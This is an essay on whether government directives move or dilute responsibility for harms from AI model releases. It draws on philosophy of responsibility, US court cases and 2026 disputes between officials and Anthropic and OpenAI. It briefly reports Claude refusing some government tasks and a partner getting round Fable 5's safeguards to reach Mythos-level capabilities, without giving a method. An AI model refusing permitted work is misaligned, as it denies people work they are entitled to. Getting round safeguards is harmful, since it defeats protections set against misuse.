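# Whether government directives transfer or dilute responsibility for the harms that follow

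## What it means to transfer, share or dilute responsibility

When a government tells an organisation what to do and harm follows, it is hard to tell who is responsible. The organisation can point to the instruction, and the government can point to the organisation's decision to follow it. Soldiers and government contractors have long faced this problem. It is newer for AI developers, when an official tells them to release or withhold a model against the advice of their own safety staff. A *directive* is any instruction from a government body to an organisation, from an informal request to a binding order. The *state principal* is the government body or official whose instruction another party acts on, and the *recipient* is the firm or official who receives the directive and acts on it or refuses.

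Suppose a company has finished a new AI model. Its safety team finds a flaw in one of the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to do damage, and advises delaying the release by eight weeks so engineers can fix it. A government agency tells the company to release the model now to a list of customers, and the company does so. An attacker then uses the flaw and causes $100 million of loss. The case does not yet specify how binding the agency's words were or whether the agency knew about the flaw, and both will matter.

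### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue over whether "the agency is responsible for the loss" often mean different things by "responsible". In the 1960s the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each tried to list the word's senses. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, counts ten or eleven senses in Feinberg's list and thinks four or five would have been enough. Discussing the release case requires four senses.

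*Causal responsibility* means only that someone's conduct helped cause the harm. The attacker has it, and so do the official who gave the instruction, the managers who complied and the engineer who switched on access for the listed customers. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the two.

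*Moral responsibility* is being open to praise or blame for an act or its outcome. Philosophers often analyse it by two conditions, control and knowledge, which *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates with a broken vase. If a running child knocks a visitor into the vase, the visitor is not to blame for breaking it, because they had no control over what happened. A visitor who breaks the vase by opening a door is not to blame either if someone had just put it behind the door and the visitor had no way of knowing it was there. An engineer who switched on access without any sign of the safety team's warning is in much the same position as the second visitor.

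*Answerability* is being the party who must explain and justify a decision when asked. A driver who has hit a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation, even if she has a justification (she swerved to miss a child, which was the right thing to do) or an excuse (her well-maintained steering failed, so she was not at fault). By giving either reply, she accepts that the damage was hers to answer for, which she would not do by saying that someone else hit the car. A firm that explains its release of a model by saying "the agency told us to" is also offering a justification or an excuse, perhaps a good one. The reply can sound like a claim that someone else did it, but the firm did release the model, and by explaining why, it accepts that it is the right party to ask.

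Gardner reaches a similar conclusion with a case in which A hits B and B knocks over C. If the blow toppled B onto C, B had no reasons for falling and so has nothing to justify. If the blow provoked B into striking C, B acted for a reason, however poor, and C can demand to hear it. A directive nearly always resembles the provocation, because it gives managers a reason that they weigh and then act on. It would resemble the blow that topples B if state officers took over the firm's servers and released the model themselves. Even then, the firm might have to explain why it did not warn the customers, just as, on Gardner's account, B may have to explain why he did not shout a warning as he fell, if a shout would have saved C.

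Accountability also requires someone who can demand an explanation. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The AI developer might face a court, an insurer and its own board, while the agency might face only a legislative committee. The two can therefore answer for the same release before forums that never compare their accounts.

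*Liability* is a legal duty to pay damages or bear a penalty. According to *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, answerability in criminal law creates a presumption of liability. Once the prosecution has proved the offence, the accused must produce evidence of a defence, such as duress, or face conviction. A person can be liable without being to blame. In one of the paper's English examples, a person who lets polluting matter into controlled water commits an offence even if he could not have known what he was doing. Someone can also be to blame without being criminally liable. A person who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is to blame for it but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. Claims for damages follow other rules, but there too a party can owe money without fault, for instance because it promised in a contract to cover a loss.

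With a few added facts, each of the four senses of responsibility applies to a different party in the release case, even leaving aside the attacker, whose guilt nobody doubts. Suppose the official knew criminals were already probing for this flaw and kept that from the firm, the firm had promised to cover its customers' losses from a failed safeguard no matter who was at fault, and an inquiry summons a chief executive who took office after the release. The engineer then helped cause the harm but is blameless. The official carries much of the blame, the new chief executive must explain a decision she had no part in, and the firm must cover its customers' losses.

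### Transfer, dilution, sharing and deflection

The claim that a directive "takes responsibility off" the firm is also ambiguous. It may mean *transfer*, in which the firm stops being responsible and the state principal becomes responsible for the release itself, not only for issuing the directive. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions under which anyone, human or not, is fit to be held responsible. The party must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have freedom and control over its choice. A directive doesn't remove the developer's capacity for judgement or its access to the safety team's advice. A claim of transfer therefore usually depends on the third condition, and the firm has to show that the directive left it no choice, or none that anyone could fairly expect it to take. *Shared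 Non-responsibility in International Law* discusses a comparable idea in international law, where coercion may give the coerced party a defence.

A transfer can also fail because the official does not take on the blame that the firm loses. Even if coercion fully excuses the firm, the official is not to blame for a flaw they did not know about and could not reasonably have discovered. The responsibility has then disappeared, and it would be false to tell a victim that it "moved to the government."

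Whether responsibility can be transferred also depends on which kind is meant. A contract or statute is enough to shift liability, as when a government agrees to pay a company's losses. No agreement or law can shift causal responsibility, because the firm's release remains part of what caused the loss. People disagree about whether blame can be shifted.

*Dilution* means that each party bears less responsibility because others bear some too. This requires responsibility for a harm to be a fixed amount that the parties divide between them. One can test for it by imagining that the agency had been blameless, say because it was honestly and reasonably mistaken, while the firm's knowledge, motives and options stayed the same. If the firm would then deserve more blame, the agency's fault had been diluting the firm's. A firm that stood to lose its licence may deserve less blame because its choice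 was harder. This is not dilution, since the harder choice would reduce the firm's blame whether or not the people applying the pressure were at fault.

*Who is responsible* illustrates an odd consequence of the fixed-amount picture by imagining a killer who recruits a million helpers, each of whom drops one grain of sand into the pit where the victim lies. If blame follows each person's causal share, nobody is significantly to blame for the death, although a million people intended it. Mellema (1988), in *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, accordingly tries to separate the factors that change how much responsibility a participant bears from those that people mistakenly think do so. The "problem of many hands" is a related but distinct problem. It is the difficulty of finding out who did what when many people contributed, and it can make an inquiry fail even if nobody's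 blame has shrunk.

*Sharing* responsibility means that several parties are responsible for one harm, and none of them necessarily bears less because of the others. Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2019), states and international organisations share responsibility when several of them commit wrongful acts that contribute to an indivisible injury. The principles do not govern a company's dealings with its own government, but their definition is usable here. The $100 million loss looks indivisible, since no one could say which dollars came from the instruction and which from the decision to follow it. By this definition, the agency and the firm share responsibility only if each did something wrong of its own and both wrongs contributed to the loss.

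One possible consequence in the *Guiding Principles* is joint and several liability, which lets an injured party claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible. In the release case, the agency and the firm would each owe the victims the full $100 million. The victims could collect it only once, and the agency and the firm could then divide the cost between themselves. If liability were instead diluted equally, each would owe $50 million, and a victim who could not sue the agency would lose half the compensation. However, *The duality of shared responsibility* warns that sharing responsibility can also diffuse it and open new gaps.

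*Deflection* is making others believe that responsibility lies elsewhere, whether or not it does. It does not require saying anything false. In the invented case, "We released the model at the government's direction" is true, but it would mislead a reader who did not know that the safety team had asked for eight weeks. The agency can also deflect by talking only about who built the faulty safeguard.

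### The parties, and whether a firm can be one of them

The parties that might bear responsibility are the government agency, the official who speaks for it, the firm as a body, and the people inside the firm. The official may say more than the agency decided, or say it more forcefully. List sorts the people inside the firm by role, and holds them individually responsible to the extent that they played the role knowingly and voluntarily. Managers and representatives *enact* what the organisation does. Directors and owners *authorise* it. Founders and policy makers *design* the organisation, and in an AI developer this group includes whoever decided how, or whether, a safety warning reaches the board. List also counts regulators among the possible authorisers, so an official outside the firm may bear some responsibility for what the firm did.

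The firm itself is a candidate for responsibility because sometimes no individual can be held responsible in proportion to the harm. Almost two hundred people died in 1987 when the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company. Yet nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths, because the courts looked for a liable individual and the failings were the organisation's. List argues that such a gap between harm and responsibility is unwelcome but does not prove that the company was the culprit. A crowd crush that no one could have foreseen leaves a gap too, and there the right conclusion is that nobody did wrong.

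His positive argument is an account of *group agency* developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group agent is an organised body that has aims and beliefs of its own and acts on them. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing aims and beliefs to them, and if a good explanation requires a property, that is at least a provisional reason to think the property is real. A firm can also meet the three conditions for responsibility, because it can have procedures for weighing right and wrong, gather information and have alternatives. In the release case, the eight-week hold proposed by the firm's own staff was an alternative, at least until the directive arrived.

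The account also explains how a firm can decide something that none of its members decided. List's example of a three-judge court also applies to a release committee. Suppose the developer's rules allow release only if the agency has authority to instruct, the customers need the model now, and monitoring can contain the flaw. The committee votes on each condition separately.

| | Agency has authority? | Customers need it now? | Monitoring can contain the flaw? | Would release? |
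|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm follows the majority on each question, its rules lead it to release a model that every member would have held back. Blaming only those who favoured the release would therefore mean blaming no one. List concludes that the responsibility of a group does not always reduce to the responsibility of its members.

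In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2024) rejects the inference. He argues that group members can act strategically, so they control how the group's attitudes form and are responsible for what it does. The table supports him on this point. If member A sees where the voting is heading and answers "no" on the agency's authority, the majority on that question flips and the release is stopped. Either of the others could have stopped it in a similar way. But A would have had to misreport a sincere opinion, and it is not obvious that a committee member should do that, or that A could always predict the other votes.

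The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Collective Responsibility* records two wider objections. Some philosophers deny that groups can be moral agents. Others think that blaming groups is unfair to individuals, and a fine on the developer would affect employees who had argued for the delay. List, following the philosopher Virginia Held, answers that an organised group can be responsible even if some of its members are not. This addresses the unfairness of blaming those employees, but does little about the financial loss to a safety engineer whose shares lose half their value after the fine.

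Someone judging the release case doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because either view requires examining the committee's rules, the votes and what each member knew. The views differ when every individual seems to have acted reasonably but the company has still acted badly. List can then hold the firm responsible, while Moen would look for the members who could have stopped it. Moen's view depends on what members could foresee and control, and a directive with a short deadline reduces both, so it seems safer to treat the firm as a party in its own right and to examine the individuals as well.

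The order of the inquiry matters because each answer narrows the next question. For example, a firm cannot claim that a directive left it no choice until someone has established what the directive required.

1. What did the agency require, and what choices did it leave to the firm?
2. Did obeying move any moral responsibility from the firm to the state?
3. Does the agency's responsibility make the firm's share smaller?
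4. Does the law give the firm a defence or other protection?
5. Can anyone make the official or the state answer, or pay?
6. What can the record prove on each of these points?

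## Establishing what the government required of the AI developer

A firm that says "the government told us to" may be describing a phone call, a contract clause, a threat or a legal order. Whoever judges the firm must first find out who gave the instruction and whether they had the power to give it. They also need to know whether the instruction required the harmful act or only permitted it, what would have happened to the firm if it had refused, and how much *discretion* the firm kept, meaning the choices the directive left to it.

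The release case differs depending on what the government required. If an official rang the chief executive and said that the agency would like the model out this month, the firm could refuse and lose only goodwill. If the firm had voluntarily signed a contract promising delivery by that date, refusing would be a breach. A threat adds a penalty for refusing, such as the loss of a licence. A binding order rests on a legal power, so refusing it breaks the law. Even a binding order usually leaves the firm some discretion. An order to release the model to certain customers might leave the firm free to warn them about the flaw or to switch off the feature that relied on the weak safeguard, in which case the firm could not blame the order if it did neither.

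Real instructions can be harder to classify. An official may give an unlawful order, and a firm with three days to reply may be unable to tell that it is unlawful. A regulator may also call something a request while making it clear that refusing will hurt the firm.

### How US courts tell persuasion from coercion

American courts have dealt with disguised threats mainly in cases on *jawboning*, which is informal pressure by officials on private companies. Usually an official has pressed a company to stop carrying or serving a speaker the official dislikes. These cases show what evidence separates a threat from a request, but they do not decide who is responsible for a later harm, because the courts ask whether the government violated the First Amendment.

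In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor pulled the listed books. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that the commission had only given advice, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threat of prosecution.

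The Court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. They asked whether someone could reasonably understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to go easy on a company can be such a threat, since it implies harsher treatment if the company refuses. Lower courts had considered the official's words and tone, her regulatory power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The Court treated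 these factors as helpful but not decisive.

Evidence that officials pressured a company does not prove that the pressure changed what the company did. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction. They had not shown that particular platforms restricted their posts because of particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and some had tightened their rules before the officials contacted them. The Court did not find that the pressure had no effect.

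In the release case, too, the agency's call may have made no difference if the chief executive had already told her staff that she would overrule the safety team. An inquiry therefore needs to establish what the firm planned before officials first contacted it, and how it handled similar models when no official called.

### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

US officials directed AI developers in several ways during 2026. The table gives the main cases in order of date.

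| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Form | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | The Pentagon sought Claude for all lawful uses | Contract term | Would have made Anthropic permit two uses it had ruled out |
| 24 February | The Secretary of War set a deadline | Threat | Attached penalties to refusing the same term |
| 27 February to 3 March | The president and the secretary cut Anthropic off | Orders to agencies and contractors | Forbade use of Anthropic's products |
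| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order under export controls | Forbade access by foreign nationals |
| By 30 June | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request | Sought release to approved partners only |
| Late June | The Commerce Department relaxed, then lifted, the June order | Permission | Let Anthropic restore access |

Anthropic develops the Claude models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The two sides agree on most of the events. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most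 of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Up to this point, the demand was a contract term. If Anthropic refused it, the company could lose its business with the department, including an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help it switch.

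The demand became a threat on 24 February, when Hegseth told Amodei at the end of a meeting that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Most of the *Vullo* pointers are present, since Hegseth controlled a great deal of the company's business and specified both the penalty and the deadline. But Anthropic would have broken no law by refusing, so this was not yet a binding order.

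Each side described the other as overreaching. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Amodei replied in public on 26 February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he refused the department's terms, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" accept them.

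Agreeing would not have required Anthropic to put anyone under surveillance. The two restrictions were promises in a usage policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Dropping them would have released the department from its promise without changing how the model behaved. Anthropic's concession would have led to mass surveillance only if officials then decided to use Claude for it. But Anthropic could not have claimed to be unaware of the risks, because Amodei had warned the department in emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

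The government might have been able to use the Defense Production Act to turn its demand into an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets him require companies to accept contracts and allocate goods and services on conditions that he sets, but courts have hardly tested these wider powers. Much would depend on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. Officials could argue that Claude without the usage policy was the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government on the demand to drop the usage policy, but that an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be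 harder to defend.

He expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest and go straight to court, because the act provides criminal penalties for disobedience. A threat without an order is more awkward for the firm, because it may change the firm's behaviour without producing anything a judge can examine. The act's liability shield, which protects firms that comply with an order, also may not cover a firm that gives in before one is issued.

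At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Donald Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

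The statute behind the designation did not give Hegseth that last power, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found. A contractor that cut off Anthropic that evening was therefore obeying an order he had no authority to give, though the contractor could hardly have known this. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises that contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing. An inquiry into a contractor's decision should look for that written direction before accepting that the firm had to act.

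The agencies' conduct is easier to trace to an instruction than the platforms' conduct was in *Murthy*. Several agencies announced within hours that they were carrying out the president's directive, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS". The government later argued in court that agencies were only choosing among optional AI models. The judge rejected that argument for the Pentagon and eight other agencies. She ruled for the government on five others because the record did not show that their interim steps amounted to a final decision.

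### Two courts on why the Pentagon acted

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. That case involved 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it.

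The timing mattered a great deal to that conclusion. The memorandum giving the government's reasons was written on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. He later told the court that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude around a military operation, but a week after that he relied only on the risk from future updates.

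The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers risks from "any person". Mondaq reports that the majority held that the government need not show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the dissent as reading a requirement of malicious intent into the statute. The majority also explained the department's motive differently, finding that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to the company's public advocacy.

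Part of the disagreement is about how much weight the evidence deserved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, notes that the majority relied on cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. When the California court considered refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model at the time and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

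The dispute is ongoing. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. For now, a permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic under FASCSA.

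The rulings also imply different consequences for refusal. If the D.C. Circuit is right, rejecting a contract term was enough to get Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. If the California court is right, the government punished Anthropic at least partly for arguing in public, and a developer that refused quietly might have been treated less harshly. The potential losses were large either way. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that reviving the measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

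A developer that signs the same clause now can cite those losses to support a claim that it had little choice. The claim is weaker for firms that signed before Hegseth carried out his threat against Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on 25 February, before Hegseth had done so, that other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Orders and requests to hold a model back

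The government also intervened to keep models from spreading. The White House objected to wider access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to exploit flaws in software. An objection does not by itself forbid anything, and the effect of this one would be hard to trace because Anthropic had its own reason for caution, the same problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. Gold recounts in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company had initially limited Mythos to a group of key partners because the model was so capable.

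The order of 12 June left Anthropic less room for choice. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use). The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. If the order was validly made under export control law, disobeying it could have brought civil and criminal penalties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order. The public description therefore came largely from Anthropic, and a court or inquiry would need the order itself.

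Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. If it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice on a Friday evening, a complete shutdown may have been the only way to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A firm that builds such controls will have more choice in how it complies with any later order, and will find it harder to blame the government if it cuts off everyone.

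The two sides disagreed about whether the order was needed. The government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports a statement in which the company suggested that the order could rest on a misunderstanding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process.

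In the last full week of June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said only that it had received notice and would begin restoring access the next day. Neither statement, as Gold quotes them, includes the conditions in the letter that lifted the order. A duty to keep a certain safeguard running would be a continuing requirement, whereas lifting the order without conditions would return the decision to Anthropic. Anthropic could still have kept Fable 5 offline after the government approved it, so it could not say that Lutnick made it release the model.

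In OpenAI's case, the White House asked the company to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, again because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI held back the wider release, but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Its reluctance does not show that officials coerced it, but the *Vullo* test considers context. If the request came after 12 June, OpenAI had just seen the government use an order to shut foreigners out of a competitor's models. Someone judging the delay would want to know whether any official mentioned that order, and whether OpenAI's own staff had already advised a slow release.

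### Loosening a safeguard and withholding a model

A directive to loosen a safeguard and a directive to withhold a model can hurt different people. If the Pentagon had got its clause and used it fully, the victims might have been Americans whose data Claude collected without good reason, or people killed because an autonomous weapon selected the wrong target. The June order affected customers who had built their work on the models and employees who lost access to them. It could also have hurt people who never used Claude. For example, a hospital without Mythos, which Anthropic had offered for defensive cybersecurity, might miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another tool.

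Harm from withholding is usually harder to prove. When a weapon kills the wrong person, investigators can work backwards from the death. The hospital would have to show that it would have had access to the model, that the model would have found the flaw, and that staff would have fixed it in time. An inquiry would also have to weigh the attacks that the order may have prevented. The order prevented less misuse than officials hoped if Anthropic was right that other public models had similar weaknesses. But if Amazon's finding was as serious as the government believed, a few weeks without Fable 5 may have been a small sacrifice.

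### Executive Order 14409 and the September accord

An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies under him. It can bind a company only as far as an act of Congress or the Constitution gives him that power. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The same limit applies to Executive Order 14409, so a developer that cites it as the reason for a release or a delay would have to identify the provision it followed and the legal power behind that provision. An instruction can also be unlawful even when the president has the authority to give it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, but found that he had given the instruction in retaliation for protected speech.

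The accord that the White House unveiled on 29 September binds developers even less. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented the administration's approach that day as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A signatory that delays a model to honour the accord is keeping its own promise, and it would break no law by ignoring the accord, although the officials who decide on its contracts may take that into account.

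## Whether obeying an instruction moves moral responsibility to the state

Suppose a government agency ordered a firm to release a model and the firm complied. The order *justifies* the release if it made releasing the model the right thing to do. It *excuses* the firm if the release was still wrong but nobody can fairly blame the firm for it. Many orders do neither, and then the firm is as much to blame as if it had acted alone.

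The difference between a justification and an excuse affects what other people should do. If the order justified the release, an engineer who blocked it was in the wrong, and another firm that receives a similar order should follow it. If the order only excused the firm, the engineer was right and the next firm should refuse if it can.

Philosophers have developed most of the arguments about obedience and responsibility by considering soldiers and jailers, whom the state commands more directly than it commands a software company. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz distinguishes several questions about a soldier who obeys an order to fight in an unjust war: whether obeying was rational given what he knew, whether he was obliged to obey, whether he is to blame, and whether a court could legitimately punish him. A firm that shows it was reasonable to comply has answered only the first question.

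### Hobbes on a promise to obey

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that responsibility can transfer to the person who authorized an act. His chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* separates the *actor*, who does something on another's behalf, from the *author*, who gave the actor authority and owns the act. When an ambassador signs a treaty, the ambassador is the actor and the king is the author. If the author commands something against the law of nature, meaning the moral rules that reason can discover, and the actor had already promised to obey, Hobbes concludes that only the author breaks that law. The actor would break it by refusing, because it requires people to keep their promises.

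On this argument, a firm that had contracted to deliver models whenever the agency asked could release the flawed model and regard the act as the agency's. If the firm had promised nothing, an official's phone call would transfer no responsibility.

Hobbes also holds an author responsible only for acts within the authority he gave. Someone who only pretends to have authority is the author of his own act. Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic would then have been his own act and not the state's, since the California court found that the statute gave him no such power. A contractor's promise to obey the state would therefore not have required it to follow the announcement.

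The argument's weak premise is that a promise can oblige someone to do wrong. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) denies that swearing to follow orders excuses soldiers or police officers who enforce unjust laws. Massimo Renzo takes a more moderate view in *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025), using the example of a promise to turn on a friend's garden irrigation. On his view, if you learn only when you reach the switch that the current will electrocute the neighbour, you still have a duty to keep the promise, but your duty not to harm the neighbour outweighs it. If you knew about the danger when you promised, the promise created no duty.

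A developer that signed a delivery contract before anyone found the flaw is in the first position. It has a real reason to deliver on time, but the danger to other people may outweigh that reason. A developer that signed knowing the contract would require a harmful release is in the second position. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* mentions that volunteer soldiers presumably enlist knowing they may receive unjust orders, which can make their promise seem more binding. But a company with that foresight can also be blamed for not negotiating an exception for safety defects before it signed.

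Hobbes's theory also returns to a firm's managers some of the responsibility it assigns to the state. In the covenant that creates the state, which Pomona College's *Authorization* reproduces, every subject authorises the sovereign's actions and agrees to own them. The managers are therefore among those who authorised the order they obeyed, and they share responsibility for it.

### Raz on deferring to a better judge

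Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the *service conception*, holds that a directive should reflect reasons that already apply to the people it addresses. An authority is legitimate if those people would act on these reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A legitimate authority's directive then replaces their own weighing of the reasons instead of adding one more reason to weigh.

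This would let an AI firm stop weighing questions that the agency is better at answering, but the firm would still have to think about others, because an authority's directives may replace only some reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the employee's concern that the task is dangerous or immoral. In the release case, the agency may know from intelligence reports which hospitals attackers are targeting, and so be better placed to decide who should receive the model first. The firm's engineers probably know more about whether the safeguard works. The directive could therefore decide who receives the model first and still leave the firm responsible for judging the safeguard.

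Raz's case is stronger where people need to coordinate. Renzo points out that an imperfect rule that everyone follows can do more good than a better rule that only some people follow. This argument would support an order holding back every developer's most capable models for a month. It gives less support to the order of 12 June, which named two models from one company, because Anthropic maintained that other public models had similar weaknesses.

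Raz thinks that legitimate directives bind even when they are mistaken, although some mistakes may disqualify them. But a firm can rely on this only if it knows that the agency is the better judge, and Placani (2021) doubts that people can know this. It would be particularly hard for a firm that has three days to reply and cannot see the classified evidence. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that being a better guide is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over someone. A rival laboratory would not gain a right to give the firm orders by having better safety engineers.

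### Estlund on fair procedures that make mistakes

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund imagines a jailer, Jason, whose prisoner has received 20 years for embezzling $1,000. Jason can see that anything above five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape after five. Estlund thinks Jason ought to keep him in jail for the full sentence. In Estlund's view, the state wrongs the prisoner, but Jason does not act wrongly by carrying out the sentence.

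The argument depends largely on how the court reached its decision. Suppose citizens decided whom to jail by voting against people they disliked. Even if every vote counted equally, nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty, so Jason would have no justification for locking anyone up. Estlund therefore requires the procedure to be an honest and competent attempt to get the right answer, a requirement he calls the *honest mistake standard*. If the procedure meets it, a subordinate should not substitute his private judgement for the result.

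Estlund also limits the authority's *range of error*. The duty to obey ends if the command is not close to what would be just on the authority's view of the facts, or if that view is not close to reasonable. Jason must not torture a prisoner, whatever the court orders, but a soldier might have to obey an order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three.

Estlund expects subordinates to contest a mistaken order, where they can, before obeying it. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), he also defends obedience only where the authority has done all anyone could expect to avoid acting unjustly and has considered any significant evidence the subordinate has. The commanded act must also be one that would be permissible if the facts were as the authority believes.

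The agency in the release case could meet these conditions. It might hear the safety team's argument for waiting eight weeks, have independent engineers test the flaw, and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that monitoring would contain the flaw while hospitals used the model. Estlund's argument would then support complying, and the mistake would be the agency's. An official who telephoned because a customer had complained about the delay would give the firm no such justification for complying.

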